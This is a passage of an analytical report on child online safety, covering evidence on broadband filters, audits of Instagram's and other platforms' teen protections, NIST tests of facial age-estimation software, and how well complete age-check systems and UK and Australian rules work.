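But much of the fall may be due to age. In the European survey, 29% of parents of 11-year-olds used a filter, compared with 15% of parents of 16-year-olds, and the older children were almost five times as likely to have seen sexual images. Children in filtered homes therefore tended to be younger and would have seen less anyway, and the comparison did not adjust for this. Assuming equal numbers of children at each age, the published percentages imply that age alone would produce a gap of about three percentage points even if filters did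 nothing. That leaves less than four points to be explained by filters and every other difference between the families.

The British survey found no overall benefit, with exposure at 39% in homes both with and without filters. Children in filtered homes were about twice as likely to have seen violent sexual images. Przybylski and Nash had published their analysis plan before collecting the data, which prevents researchers from picking the most striking comparison afterwards. They concluded that filters were entirely ineffective. With about 940 usable answers, however, the margin of error on the overall difference is roughly six points either way. The survey is good evidence against the ten-point benefit they were looking for, but it could have missed a benefit of three or four points.

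Both papers are correlational. They compare families who chose to filter with families who did not, so they can show whether children in filtered homes report less exposure, but not whether the filter is the reason. A parent may install a filter after finding violent pornography on a son's phone, and the survey would then record a filtered home with an exposed child, making the filter look less effective than it is. Strict parents may filter the internet and also keep phones out of bedrooms, which would make the filter look more effective than it is. Parents may also be wrong about their settings. By 2018 filters were on by default for new British subscribers, so some caregivers who said they had no filter may have had one running, which would make the two groups look more alike.

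Przybylski and Nash called for randomised trials, which would remove most of these problems. When Sky changed its default, researchers could have run a cheaper study by comparing children's exposure before and after the switch in homes that had ignored the email, with other providers' customers as a control group.

### What Instagram's teen settings let through

Social media companies can build a default into the service itself, so that it covers a teenager's account on any network. In September 2024 Meta announced that it would automatically place all teenage Instagram users in Teen Accounts. These accounts are private by default, limit who can message the teenager, apply the strictest setting for sensitive content and mute notifications overnight. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen these protections. Those aged 16 and 17 can loosen them themselves unless a parent has turned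 on supervision.

A count of teenagers who keep these settings would therefore include both those who never bothered to change them and those held back by the need for a parent's permission, such as a fourteen-year-old who wants a public account but doesn't dare to ask her mother. It wouldn't measure what Instagram shows teenagers while the settings are on.

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee and whistleblower, tested Meta's safety features for teenagers in March 2025. He repeated the work in June and July with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), published with two organisations that bereaved parents helped to found, reports the results. The testers reviewed 53 safety announcements on Meta's website and tested 47 of the features. They created teenage accounts, left every default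 in place, and checked the accounts immediately and again after two weeks. They used other accounts to pose as parents, bullies and adult strangers.

Testers rated 47 of Instagram's safety features. They rated 30 red, meaning that the feature no longer existed or that a tester could get around it in under three minutes. Nine were yellow, meaning they worked but with serious limitations, and eight were green. The eight features meant to limit sensitive content were all red. With the strictest content setting on, Instagram recommended sexual cartoons, brief nudity, videos of people falling to their deaths, and posts promoting self-harm. It had blocked a hashtag linked to eating disorders, but when a tester typed only part of it, the search bar suggested alternatives that led to similar material.

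Daily Sabah lists parental approval for changes to settings among the features that worked. In this test, a parent could stop a fourteen-year-old from loosening the content setting, but the setting would still let through videos of fatal accidents.

Meta said the report misrepresented its efforts on teen safety, according to TribLive. The scoring does make Instagram look worse in some respects. The 53 tools were taken from press releases, some of them years old, so discontinued tools counted as failures. A feature that reduced harm without preventing it could be rated yellow at best. Each feature also counted once, whether it was a minor reminder or a messaging restriction, so the share of features with a given rating does not measure a share of harm. The testers acknowledged that they had not measured how often teenagers encounter harmful content. Their evidence on recommendations is harder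 to dismiss, because the test accounts were shown such content without the testers trying to get around any safeguards.

How well a setting works can matter more than how many teenagers keep it. Suppose all teenagers would see the same number of harmful posts without a filter. If 95% of them keep a setting that blocks 30% of those posts, total exposure falls by 28.5%. If only 60% keep a setting that blocks 80%, it falls by 48%. Companies rarely supply the figures needed for this calculation. *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features* (2025), a study of how platforms describe their protections for young people, found a lack of evidence that the features reduce risk once they are in place.

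A larger audit followed from December 2025 to June 2026, when the Cybersafety Research Center, run jointly by New York University and Northeastern, tested 86 features on Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube with support from the campaign group Heat Initiative, according to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?*. The Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing* explains that the researchers checked whether each feature worked as described and whether a child could realistically use it. Of the 86 features, 35 met both conditions. Of the 51 that failed, 34 did not work or were trivial to get around, eight worked but were too hard to find or set up, and nine never appeared, according to Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds*.

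Duffy's CNN report, *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working*, gives failure rates of 73% for Snapchat, 66% for Instagram, 55% for YouTube and 50% for TikTok. The Instagram result is not a fully independent confirmation of Béjar's test, because Laura Edelson of Northeastern led the 2026 audit and had also overseen the review of his findings. The two projects also used different lists and criteria, so the 66% rate does not show that Instagram had improved or worsened since 2025.

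Meta called the audit "fundamentally flawed" and said, without giving figures, that teenagers with Teen Accounts see less sensitive content, get less unwanted contact and spend less time on Instagram at night. Some of its objections are reasonable. The researchers had counted a prompt to reconsider bullying comments as missing, and Meta replied that the prompt is not meant to appear when two users follow each other. Meta and the researchers also disagree about what the protection against messages from adults is supposed to do. An adult could not start a conversation with a teenager who did not follow them, but could reply without restriction if the teenager wrote first. Meta regards that as the teenager's choice, while the researchers consider the protection compromised.

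The defaults that passed the audit were simple. Instagram makes new teenage accounts private, and TikTok gives children under 13 a version with no search or messaging. Both remove a function, so they do not depend on software recognising harmful content. Many of the features that failed relied on lists of forbidden words, which a misspelling could defeat. Edelson's main lesson from the audit was that making the default experience the safest one "works very well". Her results support this for private accounts and removed functions, but much less for content filters, which can let harmful posts through even when they are on by default.

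### Protections that parents have to switch on

Parental controls usually do nothing until an adult finds them and sets them up. Fortune (2025) reported that 47% of parents in a 2025 survey by the Family Online Safety Institute and Ipsos said they fully used the controls available to them. The survey covered seven kinds, including web filters, time limits and spending limits. The 47% is self-reported and excludes parents who used only some of their controls, so it doesn't measure how many used none. Sky's records, by contrast, showed that only 3% of existing customers had turned on its filter in the first year, although many would have had no children at home.

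Parents who use controls tend to like them. In its reply to the 2026 audit, YouTube said that 84% of parents who had used its supervised accounts agreed that the tools made them confident in their child's safety. In Ofcom's 2015 survey, 97% of parents with a broadband filter called it useful, yet the Oxford studies found little or no benefit from such filters. Parents may like controls more because they feel reassured than because their children see different content.

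Some of the stronger protections exist only as parental controls. The 2026 audit found that teenagers could snooze the break reminders it tested on Instagram and YouTube and keep scrolling. Meta and YouTube pointed out that teenagers cannot dismiss a time limit set by a parent, but this helps only the families who set one. Researchers at the London School of Economics and the children's rights group 5Rights found that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat had shifted from protective defaults towards parental controls (LSE, *New report signals more work needed in child online safety*, 2026).

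OpenAI turns on ChatGPT's teen mode automatically, but parents receive alerts about self-harm or disordered eating only after linking their account to their teenager's. Torney and Radesky write in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that outsiders don't know how many accounts are linked. They add that parental controls on social media have failed to help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. The parents who do link an account may be those who already watch their teenagers most closely.

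## How accurately software estimates age from a face

A teen mode protects only teenagers the company recognises as such. Some ChatGPT users can prove that they are adults with just a selfie, and the share of minors who pass such a check depends on how well software judges age from a face. The most detailed public evidence comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that first tested such software in 2014.

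### How NIST tests the software

NIST has been evaluating age-estimation software since September 2023. Developers anywhere can take part for free and can submit a new algorithm every four months, according to NIST's project page. The agency runs each algorithm on photographs its developers have never seen and compares the estimates with ages from official records.

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) presented its first results, for six algorithms, in May 2024. The August 2025 update covered 33 algorithms from 20 developers. NIST numbers successive entries from the same developer, so idemia-001 and idemia-002 are two versions from the French company Idemia.

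The photographs, about eleven million in all, come from four official collections.

| Collection | Photographs | Who took them | Main use in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | 6.2 million | US consular offices in Mexico | Comparison with 2014, and children |
| Border | 2.7 million | US immigration officers, with webcams | Effect of poor image quality |
| Mugshots | 1.5 million | US police, after arrests | Accuracy on standard photographs |
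| Application | 1.1 million | US immigration offices | Age limits, sex and region of birth |

### Why the average error is misleading

Developers usually report accuracy as the mean absolute error, the average gap in years between estimated and true age. Overestimates and underestimates count equally, so an estimate of either 14 or 20 for a 17-year-old is an error of three years.

Hanaoka and colleagues report mean absolute error but consider it inappropriate for checking an age limit, because it does not show how many estimates are far too high. Suppose two algorithms each have a mean absolute error of three years on the same 100 seventeen-year-olds, and a service admits anyone the algorithm it uses estimates to be 25 or older. The first algorithm adds three years to every age, so nobody gets in. The second is exactly right for 70 of them and ten years too high for the other 30, so those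 30 get in.

The NIST test produced a similar result. For girls aged 14 to 17 in the application photographs, an early algorithm from the British company Yoti had a smaller average error (3.4 years) than one from the Lithuanian company Nominder (3.9 years). But Yoti's algorithm judged 9.0% of the girls to be 25 or older, compared with 2.1% for Nominder's.

The average error is still useful for tracking progress. On the visa photographs, which NIST also used in 2014, the lowest average error has fallen from 4.3 years to 2.6. But each newer algorithm was more accurate than the 2014 leader on at most about two-thirds of the photographs, so an algorithm with a lower average error can still do worse on a particular face.

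### Choosing a challenge age

Services allow for these errors by setting a challenge age above the legal limit and sending anyone who looks younger than it to a further check. When the legal limit is 18, the challenge age is commonly 25.

If the threshold is an estimated age of 25, a seventeen-year-old passes as an adult only if the software overestimates their age by more than seven years. NIST calls such a pass a false positive. An adult whose estimate falls below 25 is a false negative and needs a further check, even if the software correctly estimated their age as 22.

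The August 2025 results for idemia-001, one of the most accurate algorithms, show how the two errors trade off.

| Challenge age | Seventeen-year-olds who pass, per 1,000 | Adults who need a further check, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 24 | 130 |
| 28 | 7 | 190 |

Raising the challenge age by three years stops most of the seventeen-year-olds who would have passed. On a service where 5,000 seventeen-year-olds and 100,000 adults take the check, it would reduce the number of minors passed as adults from 120 to 35 and increase the number of adults sent to a further check from 13,000 to 19,000. That is about 70 extra adult checks for each extra minor stopped. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how harmful the permissive mode is and how much trouble the further check causes.

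NIST calls the share of adults sent to a further check "inconvenience", and calculates it by giving every year of age from 18 to 71 the same weight. The seven ages from 18 to 24 make up 13% of that range, so at a challenge age of 25 even an algorithm that never made a mistake would send 130 adults in 1,000 to a further check. At 28 it would send 185, almost as many as idemia-001. Nearly all of the burden on adults comes from the gap between 18 and the challenge age, so better software helps them mainly by letting a service lower the challenge age.

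A service with young users would get much worse results than these figures. At a challenge age of 25, idemia-001 did not pass 96% of eighteen-year-olds and 87% of twenty-year-olds, who would need a further check. If half of a service's adult users were aged 18 to 24, even software that estimated age perfectly would send that half to a further check.

### How much algorithms differ

The choice of algorithm matters as much as the choice of challenge age. At a challenge age of 25, the share of seventeen-year-olds who passed ranged from 1.9% with idemia-002 to 52% with hzailu-001. The middle-ranked algorithm, ondato-001, passed 7.8%, and 15 of the 33 algorithms passed more than 10%. All 33 would satisfy a rule that requires only "facial age estimation".

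| Algorithm | Age 14, passed at 25 | Age 15, passed at 25 | Age 16, passed at 25 | Age 17, passed at 25 | Age 17, passed at 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idemia-002 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| idemia-001 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| yoti-003 | 1.0% | 1.7% | 3.9% | 6.7% | 1.9% |
| ondato-001 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 4.7% | 7.8% | 1.8% |
| hzailu-001 | 24.6% | 33.6% | 44.4% | 52.2% | 26.3% |

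The rates rise steeply with age, because a fourteen-year-old has to look more than ten years older to pass. With idemia-001, one in 1,000 fourteen-year-olds passed, compared with 24 in 1,000 seventeen-year-olds. A single error rate for "minors" therefore depends heavily on how many of them are nearly 18. The youngest teenagers, whom a company may most want to keep in the restricted mode, are also the least likely to pass.

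A service with a weaker algorithm can compensate by raising its challenge age. To let through no more than 1% of seventeen-year-olds, it would need a challenge age of 26 with the algorithm from the US company Regula, 30 with yoti-003 and 36 with hzailu-001. With hzailu-001, most people in their early thirties would have to show a document.

In the simple model of harm described earlier, the tier cut harm by 54% if 10% of minors passed as adults. The rates above can replace that illustrative 10%. idemia-001 passed 1.1% of minors as adults, averaged over ages 14 to 17. With the other values unchanged, the tier would cut harm by 59%, compared with 60% for a perfect age check. Almost all of the remaining harm would come from what the restricted mode lets through and from teenagers who move to another service. This assumes that the laboratory rates hold in real use and that every minor sent to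 a further check fails it.

### Sex, region of birth and image quality

The rates for each year of age are averages over 12 groups, divided by sex and six regions of birth. At a challenge age of 25, idemia-001 passed an average of 2.4% of seventeen-year-olds. It passed none of the boys born in Eastern Europe and 9% of the girls born in West Africa, plus or minus three percentage points.

At the same challenge age, 30 of the 33 algorithms passed a larger share of 14- to 17-year-old girls than of boys in that age group. The algorithm yoti-003 passed 5.6% of the girls and 0.8% of the boys.

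The pattern by region varies more between algorithms. Neurotechnology's first algorithm passed 84% of seventeen-year-old boys born in West Africa and 6% of those born in Eastern Europe. Its second algorithm reduced the West African figure to 10% but passed 37% of boys born in East Asia. Dermalog-002, from a German company, had its highest pass rate, 31%, among girls born in Eastern Europe.

When an algorithm overestimates the ages of people in one group, minors in that group get less protection and adults face fewer further checks. Underestimating their ages has the opposite effect. Two services with the same overall error rate could therefore distribute their errors very differently among users.

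Hanaoka and colleagues use region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. They leave out countries such as the United States, Britain and France, where immigration makes birthplace a poor guide, so their results do not give an error rate for a Black teenager born in London, for example. They do not measure skin tone from the photographs, because how it appears depends on the lighting and the camera, and because it is only one of many facial features that could affect an estimate.

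Poor photographs usually make errors more common. Immigration officers take border photographs quickly, often with the person's head turned or a bright background behind it. When Hanaoka and colleagues switched from application to border photographs, the share of 14- to 17-year-olds who passed with yoti-003 at a challenge age of 25 rose from 0.8% to 7.7% for boys and from 5.6% to 19.7% for girls. The changes were much smaller with idemia-001, from 0.4% to 0.8% for boys and from 1.2% to 1.5% for girls. A phone selfie may be sharper than either kind of photograph, but no one controls the lighting or angle when a teenager takes one at home.

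### The measure of ineffectiveness

NIST also combines the error rates for different ages into one figure, which it calls "ineffectiveness". The calculation takes the share of people of each age who pass and weights it by two things, the number of people of that age in the population and the likelihood that they would try to get in:

Ineffectiveness = sum of (population × likelihood of trying × share who pass) ÷ sum of (population × likelihood of trying)

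The sums include every age below the legal limit. Hanaoka and colleagues assume, for illustration, that 60% of seventeen-year-olds would attempt the check but only 1.1% of thirteen-year-olds. They call this model ad hoc and expect analysts to replace it with local evidence. Weighting errors by how likely people are to attempt the check is sound, because an error does no harm if the people it would affect never attempt it.

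But the published figures do not match that description. The August 2025 table lists an ineffectiveness of 0.4% for idemia-001 at a challenge age of 25, while applying the stated weights to the algorithm's error rates for ages 14 to 17 gives about 1.9%. Reversing the weights, so that fourteen-year-olds count most and seventeen-year-olds least, reproduces the 0.4%. It also reproduces the figures for weak algorithms, including 29.3% for hzailu-001. NIST appears to have applied the weights backwards, which makes every algorithm look safer than it would under the stated weights.

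The report's low figures also appear in *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026), which gives one vendor's weighted rate as 2.9% at a challenge age of 25 and 0.3% at 31. These numbers match Yoti's first algorithm. With the weights in the intended order, the 2.9% would be about 9%. The weighting problem does not affect the rates for each year of age, so they are a better basis for decisions.

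### Limits of 13 and 16

Many AI services also have a minimum age of 13, and a challenge age helps much less there. With the same seven-year gap, the challenge age would be 20, so nearly every teenager entitled to use the service would need a further check. Many of them have no identity document.

Average errors are smaller for children than for adults. In the visa photographs, the most accurate algorithm was off by about four months for babies under one and by 3.5 years for thirty-year-olds. But a two-year error matters more when a service has to tell a twelve-year-old from a thirteen-year-old. In 2024 a Yoti algorithm correctly placed 57% of 13- to 16-year-olds in that age band and had a false positive rate of 8.3% for children aged 8 to 12, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. Rijo reports that Ofcom found current methods separate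 adults from minors reasonably well, but far fewer can tell a fourteen-year-old from a sixteen-year-old.

### Results from 2026

NIST has continued to add algorithms, including the first entry from the US company Bynn Intelligence in June 2026 (NIST, 2026). In the May update, Dermalog had the lowest false positive rate at a challenge age of 25, 1.7% plus or minus one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Its January 2025 entry had passed 15.2% of seventeen-year-olds. The article does not give the ages or photographs used for the new rate, so the two figures may not be directly comparable, but they suggest that a developer can improve quickly.

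Biometric Update also reports that the newest algorithms have smaller average errors and smaller gaps between demographic groups. Innovatrics, a Slovak company, brought its average error for people born in East Africa below 3.5 years.

In the May update, an algorithm from Entrust had a false negative rate of 6.0% for women, the lowest so far, and 12.8% for men. If NIST used a challenge age of 25 and weighted ages as it did in 2025, even perfectly accurate software would have a rate of 13%. A rate of 6.0% would then mean that the algorithm overestimates the ages of many young women. Those women would avoid a further check, but an algorithm that estimates 20-year-old women to be 25 may do the same for 17-year-old girls.

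No algorithm is best for every purpose. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, notes that the rankings change with the weighting of ages, the demographic groups, the image resolution and the threshold. NIST now publishes more of the detail a service would need to choose an algorithm for its own users. For example, NIST's (2026) report card for Innovatrics charts the share of sixteen-year-olds who pass at each challenge age, with separate results for different photo collections.

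### What the test leaves out

NIST tests algorithms on stored photographs. Its evaluation does not cover live sessions, in which a person can adjust their position and try again, or measure the effects of disguises, cosmetics or deliberate deception. The people in the photographs were applying for visas or crossing a border and had little reason to try to look older.

Some of NIST's smaller experiments suggest that a second attempt at an age check could produce a different result. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits by Noah Kalina, an artist who has photographed himself in nearly the same pose every day since 2000. Even the most consistent algorithm's errors had a standard deviation of about two years. The six algorithms in the original report also overestimated his age by around five years, and the researchers could not say why.

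The researchers also analysed a one-minute phone video of a member of their team. The age estimates varied while he sat almost still and varied more when he talked, smiled or frowned. They tended to be higher when he wore thick-rimmed glasses.

Unlimited attempts would let a minor exploit such variation. If a seventeen-year-old had a 2.4% chance of passing each time and the attempts were independent, five attempts would give an 11% chance of passing at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because someone who looks young in one selfie will probably look young in the next, so the true figure should be lower. But a service that allows retries cannot assume that the pass rate for a single photograph still applies.

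Developers take part voluntarily, as NIST noted when it announced the first results, so a service may use software the agency has never tested. Persona, which checks ages for ChatGPT, was not among the 20 developers in the August 2025 report. Unless Persona uses an algorithm from one of them, those results give no error rate for ChatGPT's selfie check. The test also covers only one component of an age check. *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025) lists the detection of live faces, the detection of attempts to deceive the camera, and the fallback for people who do not pass as outside its scope.

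## Age checks tested as complete systems

Self-declaration, the cheapest age check, is the baseline for judging any more elaborate system and the trouble it causes.

### False ages at sign-up

In August 2024, 22% of UK children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had one that gave their age as 18 or over, according to Ofcom research reported by Biometric Update. Among 8- to 15-year-olds the share was 20%. Ofcom's 2022 pilot found 32% among 8- to 17-year-olds, but Ofcom changed the questionnaire afterwards, so the two figures don't show that fewer children were lying.

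Many of these children never claimed to be 18. In Ofcom's *Children’s Online User Ages Wave 4 Quantitative Research Study Technical Report*, the researchers calculate a profile's current age by adding the time a child has had it to the age entered at sign-up. An eight-year-old who claims to be 13, the usual minimum, therefore has an adult profile five years later, at the real age of 13. That can unlock the service's adult content without the child doing anything more.

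Ofcom treats its results as minimum estimates. For example, if a child had entered a false age but couldn't say how long ago, the researchers assumed that no time had passed. The technical report describes the wave from January and February 2025, in which 1,544 of the 1,793 respondents gave enough information for the calculation. Respondents answered through a parent's account with the polling company YouGov, which may have discouraged some from admitting to a false age. Ofcom has since cancelled the next wave, calling the method "no longer feasible" now that its child-protection codes apply. The series therefore stops before July 2025, when UK law began to require stronger checks.

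Reporters for BBC News' *'It's so easy to lie'* had as little trouble as the children. They opened accounts on several major platforms by entering new email addresses and an adult age, and no platform asked for proof of age.

If 22% of minors pass as adults and the other values stay the same, the simple model described earlier gives a 47% cut in harm. But the 22% figure comes from social media services that gave children little reason to claim to be 18. A chatbot that visibly refused things to teenagers would give them a reason, so more would probably lie about their age.

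### How the steps of a check combine

A complete system adds other steps to the software that estimates age from a face. Liveness detection first tests whether the camera is pointing at a real person rather than a picture, a recording or a mask. The software then estimates the person's age. Anyone who looks younger than the challenge age goes to a fallback, such as an identity document or a bank record. Finally, the service stores the result so that the user doesn't have to repeat the check at every visit.

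A minor who gets through any one of these steps gains access, so the errors add up. Suppose 1,000 seventeen-year-olds try, and 100 of them present a false face to the camera. The live-person check catches 90 of those 100. The other 900 show their own faces to one of the better algorithms in the NIST test, which passes 2.4% of seventeen-year-olds at a challenge age of 25. Everyone who fails goes to the fallback, where 5% get through with someone else's document. Apart from the 2.4%, these figures are invented for illustration.

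| Step | Seventeen-year-olds who reach it | Pass as adults |
|---|---|---|
| False face shown to the camera | 100 | 10 |
| Own face shown to the camera | 900 | 22 |
| Fallback to a document | 968 | 48 |
| Whole system | 1,000 | 80 |

The whole system lets through 8%, or 80 in 1,000, which is more than three times the error rate of the age-estimation software. Most of the failures happen at the fallback, because nearly everyone reaches it. Perfect age estimation would reduce the number let through from 80 to 60, while halving the fallback's error rate would reduce it to 56. Without the live-person check, all 100 false faces would get through, raising the total to about 166.

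Teenagers who try to fool a camera-based age check are probably also the ones who would borrow an identity document, so the same people may fail one step and pass the next. The 32 services that Ofcom examined for its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) offered three methods each on average. The choice helps adults who have no passport, but it also lets a determined minor look for the weakest method.

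If a service stores the result of an age check, any mistake persists. Ofcom inferred that many services store results, because the number of checks peaked in August 2025 and then declined. It notes that a service may attach the result to an account or to a device. An adult result attached to a family tablet would cover every child who uses it. Repeating the check would limit this problem, but it would inconvenience adults and give minors more chances to pass by luck.

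### Australia's trial

The Australian government paid for the broadest test of commercial age checks so far. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a company that certifies age-assurance products, ran the trial and published the final report in August 2025. The trial covered 48 providers and the report has ten volumes, according to Biometric Update's *Takeaways from the final report on Australia’s Age Assurance Technology Trial*. Separate volumes cover age verification, estimation, inference, combining several methods in sequence, parental control and parental consent.

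The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial* (2025) concludes that age assurance can be done in Australia "privately, efficiently and effectively". It found that there was no substantial technological obstacle, that providers handled data securely, and that no single solution suits every context. It reports that the trial independently validated providers' claims about their products.

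These findings are about feasibility. A service deciding whether to rely on a product needs to know what share of fifteen-year-olds get past it, and the word "effectively" does not give that figure. Biometric Update's *Age assurance tech trial highlights providers for verification, estimation* reports that the organisers presented the results as an examination of what is possible, not as a recommendation of particular technologies. It also says the trial's report acknowledges problems at a threshold of 13. NIST's results point to the same difficulty.

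The methods also establish different things. *Part C* of the Age Assurance Technology Trial, on age verification, covers accuracy, resistance to circumvention, the handling of personal data and suitability for different populations. A document check can do well on all four and still be useless to someone who has no document. The Australian Government describes inference as drawing on existing information about a user, which is broader than Ofcom's definition. Parental consent establishes that somebody has agreed, but the service still has to find out whether that person is an adult and the child's parent.

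According to the government's summary of the trial, tools exist to deal with AI-generated fakes, forged documents and the use of VPNs, which hide a user's location. But a given service may not have switched these tools on, and they may not keep working for long against teenagers who swap advice at school.

John Pane, chair of the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, sat on the trial's advisory board as a privacy specialist. He resigned in August 2025 over the preliminary report and its press release. The group said that some claims in these documents contradicted the trial's evidence, and that the final report vindicated its criticism.

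The choice of tester is also open to question. A company that certifies age checks stands to gain if governments require them, so it has an interest in finding that they work. This is a reason for someone else to repeat the tests, not evidence that the company misreported them. According to the Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Progress update*, the team considered feedback from the responsible government department, the online safety regulator and the privacy regulator, and discussed its evolving findings with the advisory board. Biometric Update reported that providers could also respond to findings about their own products before publication. Such reviews can catch errors, but none is a second measurement by a team with no stake in the results.

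### How often children get past a check

*Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a BMG Research survey for the British government, comes closer than a trial to showing what happens in everyday use. Of the 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 surveyed in May 2026, 39% said they had got past at least one age check, and another 14% said they had tried and failed.

Among the children who had passed a check, 63% had pretended to be someone older, or 24% of all children. The most common method was giving a false date of birth (45% of those who pretended). Far fewer used a parent's or relative's identification (11%), altered images and disguises (6%), or someone else's identification (5%).

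Those last three figures cover only the children who pretended to be older. As shares of all children, they are roughly 2.6%, 1.2% and 1.4%. These shares understate how often strong checks fail, because most children had never encountered one. Only 26% had encountered a face check. If all the children who used altered images or disguises did so on a face check, about 5% or 6% of those who had encountered one had beaten it that way. By the same reasoning, about 15% of the children who had ever had to upload a government ID (17% of the total) had got past a check with a relative's. Both estimates are rough, because BMG did not link each trick to a particular check, a relative's details may also work for a payment card check, and children may not have admitted everything.

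| Type of check | Children who had met it | Of those, share who think it effective |
|---|---|---|
| Tick box | 57% | Under half |
| Date of birth | 56% | 50% |
| Face check | 26% | 73% |
| Payment card | 17% | 74% |
| Government ID | 17% | 86% |
| Third-party ID app | 14% | 79% |

The children ranked the checks in the order one would expect, with the ones they meet most often at the bottom. These are only opinions, and a child who has never tried to fool an ID check may overrate it.

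Other survey results look much lower. In Ofcom research published in May 2026, only 5% of children said they had bypassed an age gate, although 16% thought they could, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms*. Ofcom's sample started at age 8 and BMG's at 11, and the BMG question explicitly counted tick boxes and dates of birth, which many children may not consider age gates. Ofcom says that circumvention appears low but that children may under-report it. Neither survey measures how often a particular product's age check fails, which would require recruiting minors, asking them to try to get past it, and counting how many succeed.

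Even that test would miss one kind of failure. In the BMG survey, 4% of all children said a parent had helped them get around a check. If a father shows his own passport and live face and then hands his child the phone, every component has worked correctly, because the document is genuine and belongs to the adult in front of the camera. Better software wouldn't detect that the system had verified the wrong user.

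Getting past a check seems to matter for what children see. Among those who had bypassed a check and had seen explicit sexual content in the previous three months, 35% said they had seen it only after getting past a check, and 45% had seen it both that way and otherwise. The remaining fifth or so either saw it without having to bypass anything or couldn't say. These figures cannot show that the bypass caused the exposure, because teenagers who want such content have more reason both to bypass checks and to look for it elsewhere.

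### What "highly effective" requires

Britain's Online Safety Act requires pornography services to use age assurance that is "highly effective" at determining whether a user is a child, so that children are "not normally able" to encounter the material. Social media and other services that carry user-generated content must also use it if they are likely to be used by children and do not prohibit pornography or content about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

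Ofcom's guidance defines the phrase by four criteria. Technical accuracy is how well the method tells adults from children in tests, and services usually demonstrate it with error rates or an outside certificate. Robustness is how well the method works in real conditions, including when people try to deceive it. Reliability means that the method keeps giving dependable results, and fairness means that it works for different groups of people. The guidance also lists seven methods that can meet the criteria: photo ID, face estimation, credit cards, bank records, checks by mobile networks, age estimates based on an email address, and digital identity services.

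Regula, which sells identity checks and so has an interest in the details, points out that the guidance sets no universal numerical threshold for the key measures. Each service has to decide what share of minors near the age limit it can accept. Companies asked Ofcom for numerical thresholds during its consultations in 2023 and 2024, and an Ofcom official replied that they "may play a role" over time, according to Biometric Update.

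A numerical accuracy standard for age checks would be hard to write. A 1% limit on minors passed as adults would mean little unless the rule also specified their ages. A threshold for laboratory accuracy would also ignore borrowed documents, which may cause more failures than the software does. Still, a regulator could specify the ages, conditions and attempted deceptions for a test, and publish each system's results. Without such a test, a service can meet all four criteria on paper while outsiders can't tell whether it lets through 2% of seventeen-year-olds or 20%.

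Ofcom's first report on how services use age checks provides little evidence of how well the checks work. The 32 services completed more than 69 million checks between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. On average, 57.8% of the people who completed a check were classed as adults, or as older than the challenge age. The other 42.2% include adults who looked too young and went on to another check, and Ofcom cannot tell how many of them passed it. The 57.8% may include an unknown number of minors.

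The report also found that some services had left out a live-person check or a challenge age, although the guidance calls for both. In the example above, leaving out the live-person check doubled the number of minors who got through. Ofcom does look at individual cases. In September 2026 it was investigating whether the device-level checks used by Pornhub's owner meet the standard, according to Burt (2026) in *Aylo’s device-level age checks may not meet ‘highly-effective’ bar*.

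The British government plans to ban under-16s from ten of the largest social media platforms from March 2027, and it asked the regulator, Ofcom, how services could tell who is 16. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *UK social media ban*, Ofcom accepts four methods in its response, *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026): photo ID matching, bank records, digital ID services and face estimation. Face estimation can be wrong by a few years, so Ofcom suggests backing it up with a second method. It excludes credit cards, mobile network checks and email-based checks because they can only show that someone is 18. It also rejects parental consent and self-declaration.

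Ofcom will again leave the choice of age-check method to the platforms. Its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told the BBC that countries with strict rules for pornography sites had found the rules did not work. The regulator also concedes that no method is "completely robust" against children who try to get around it (Jackson, 2026, *Ofcom sets out "highly effective" UK age checks for Under 16s*), and it plans to report on circumvention within a year of the ban taking effect.

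### What the checks cost adults and older teenagers

All four methods depend at some point on photo ID, which a bank or digital ID service will have asked for even if the platform does not. Ofcom estimates that about 94% of 16- and 17-year-olds have photo ID. The rest, more than 100,000 teenagers without a passport or driving licence, could at first be locked out of services they are old enough to use, according to Slashdot's *UK Social Media Ban May Lock Out More Than 100,000 Teens* (2026), relaying a Guardian report. Many adults will also have to prove their age, though platforms may exempt people whose existing accounts show that they are old enough.

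The algorithm in the example above sends about 130 adults in 1,000 to a further check. If one in twenty of those had no usable document, six or seven adults in every 1,000 would be shut out. They would need a way to appeal, but Ofcom found that many services have none. Some only let users try the same method again, which is little help to a 30-year-old whose age the software consistently estimates as 20. Only six of the 32 services could supply figures on how many appeals succeeded.

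People who do have a document run the risk that someone steals the copy they provide. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed a breach at an outside company that handled its customer support. The breach exposed government ID data belonging to British users, and Jackson cites it among the reasons many adults don't want to give personal documents or financial details to age-check companies they have never heard of. By contrast, 71% of the children in the BMG survey who had been through a check trusted that their information was secure, though only 22% trusted it strongly.

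Making a check stricter increases this risk. On a service with ten million adult users, raising the challenge age from 25 to 28 with the same algorithm would add about 600,000 documents or bank checks to handle. A company can limit the damage by deleting the document and keeping only the result, but appeals make this harder because staff need evidence to review a disputed decision.

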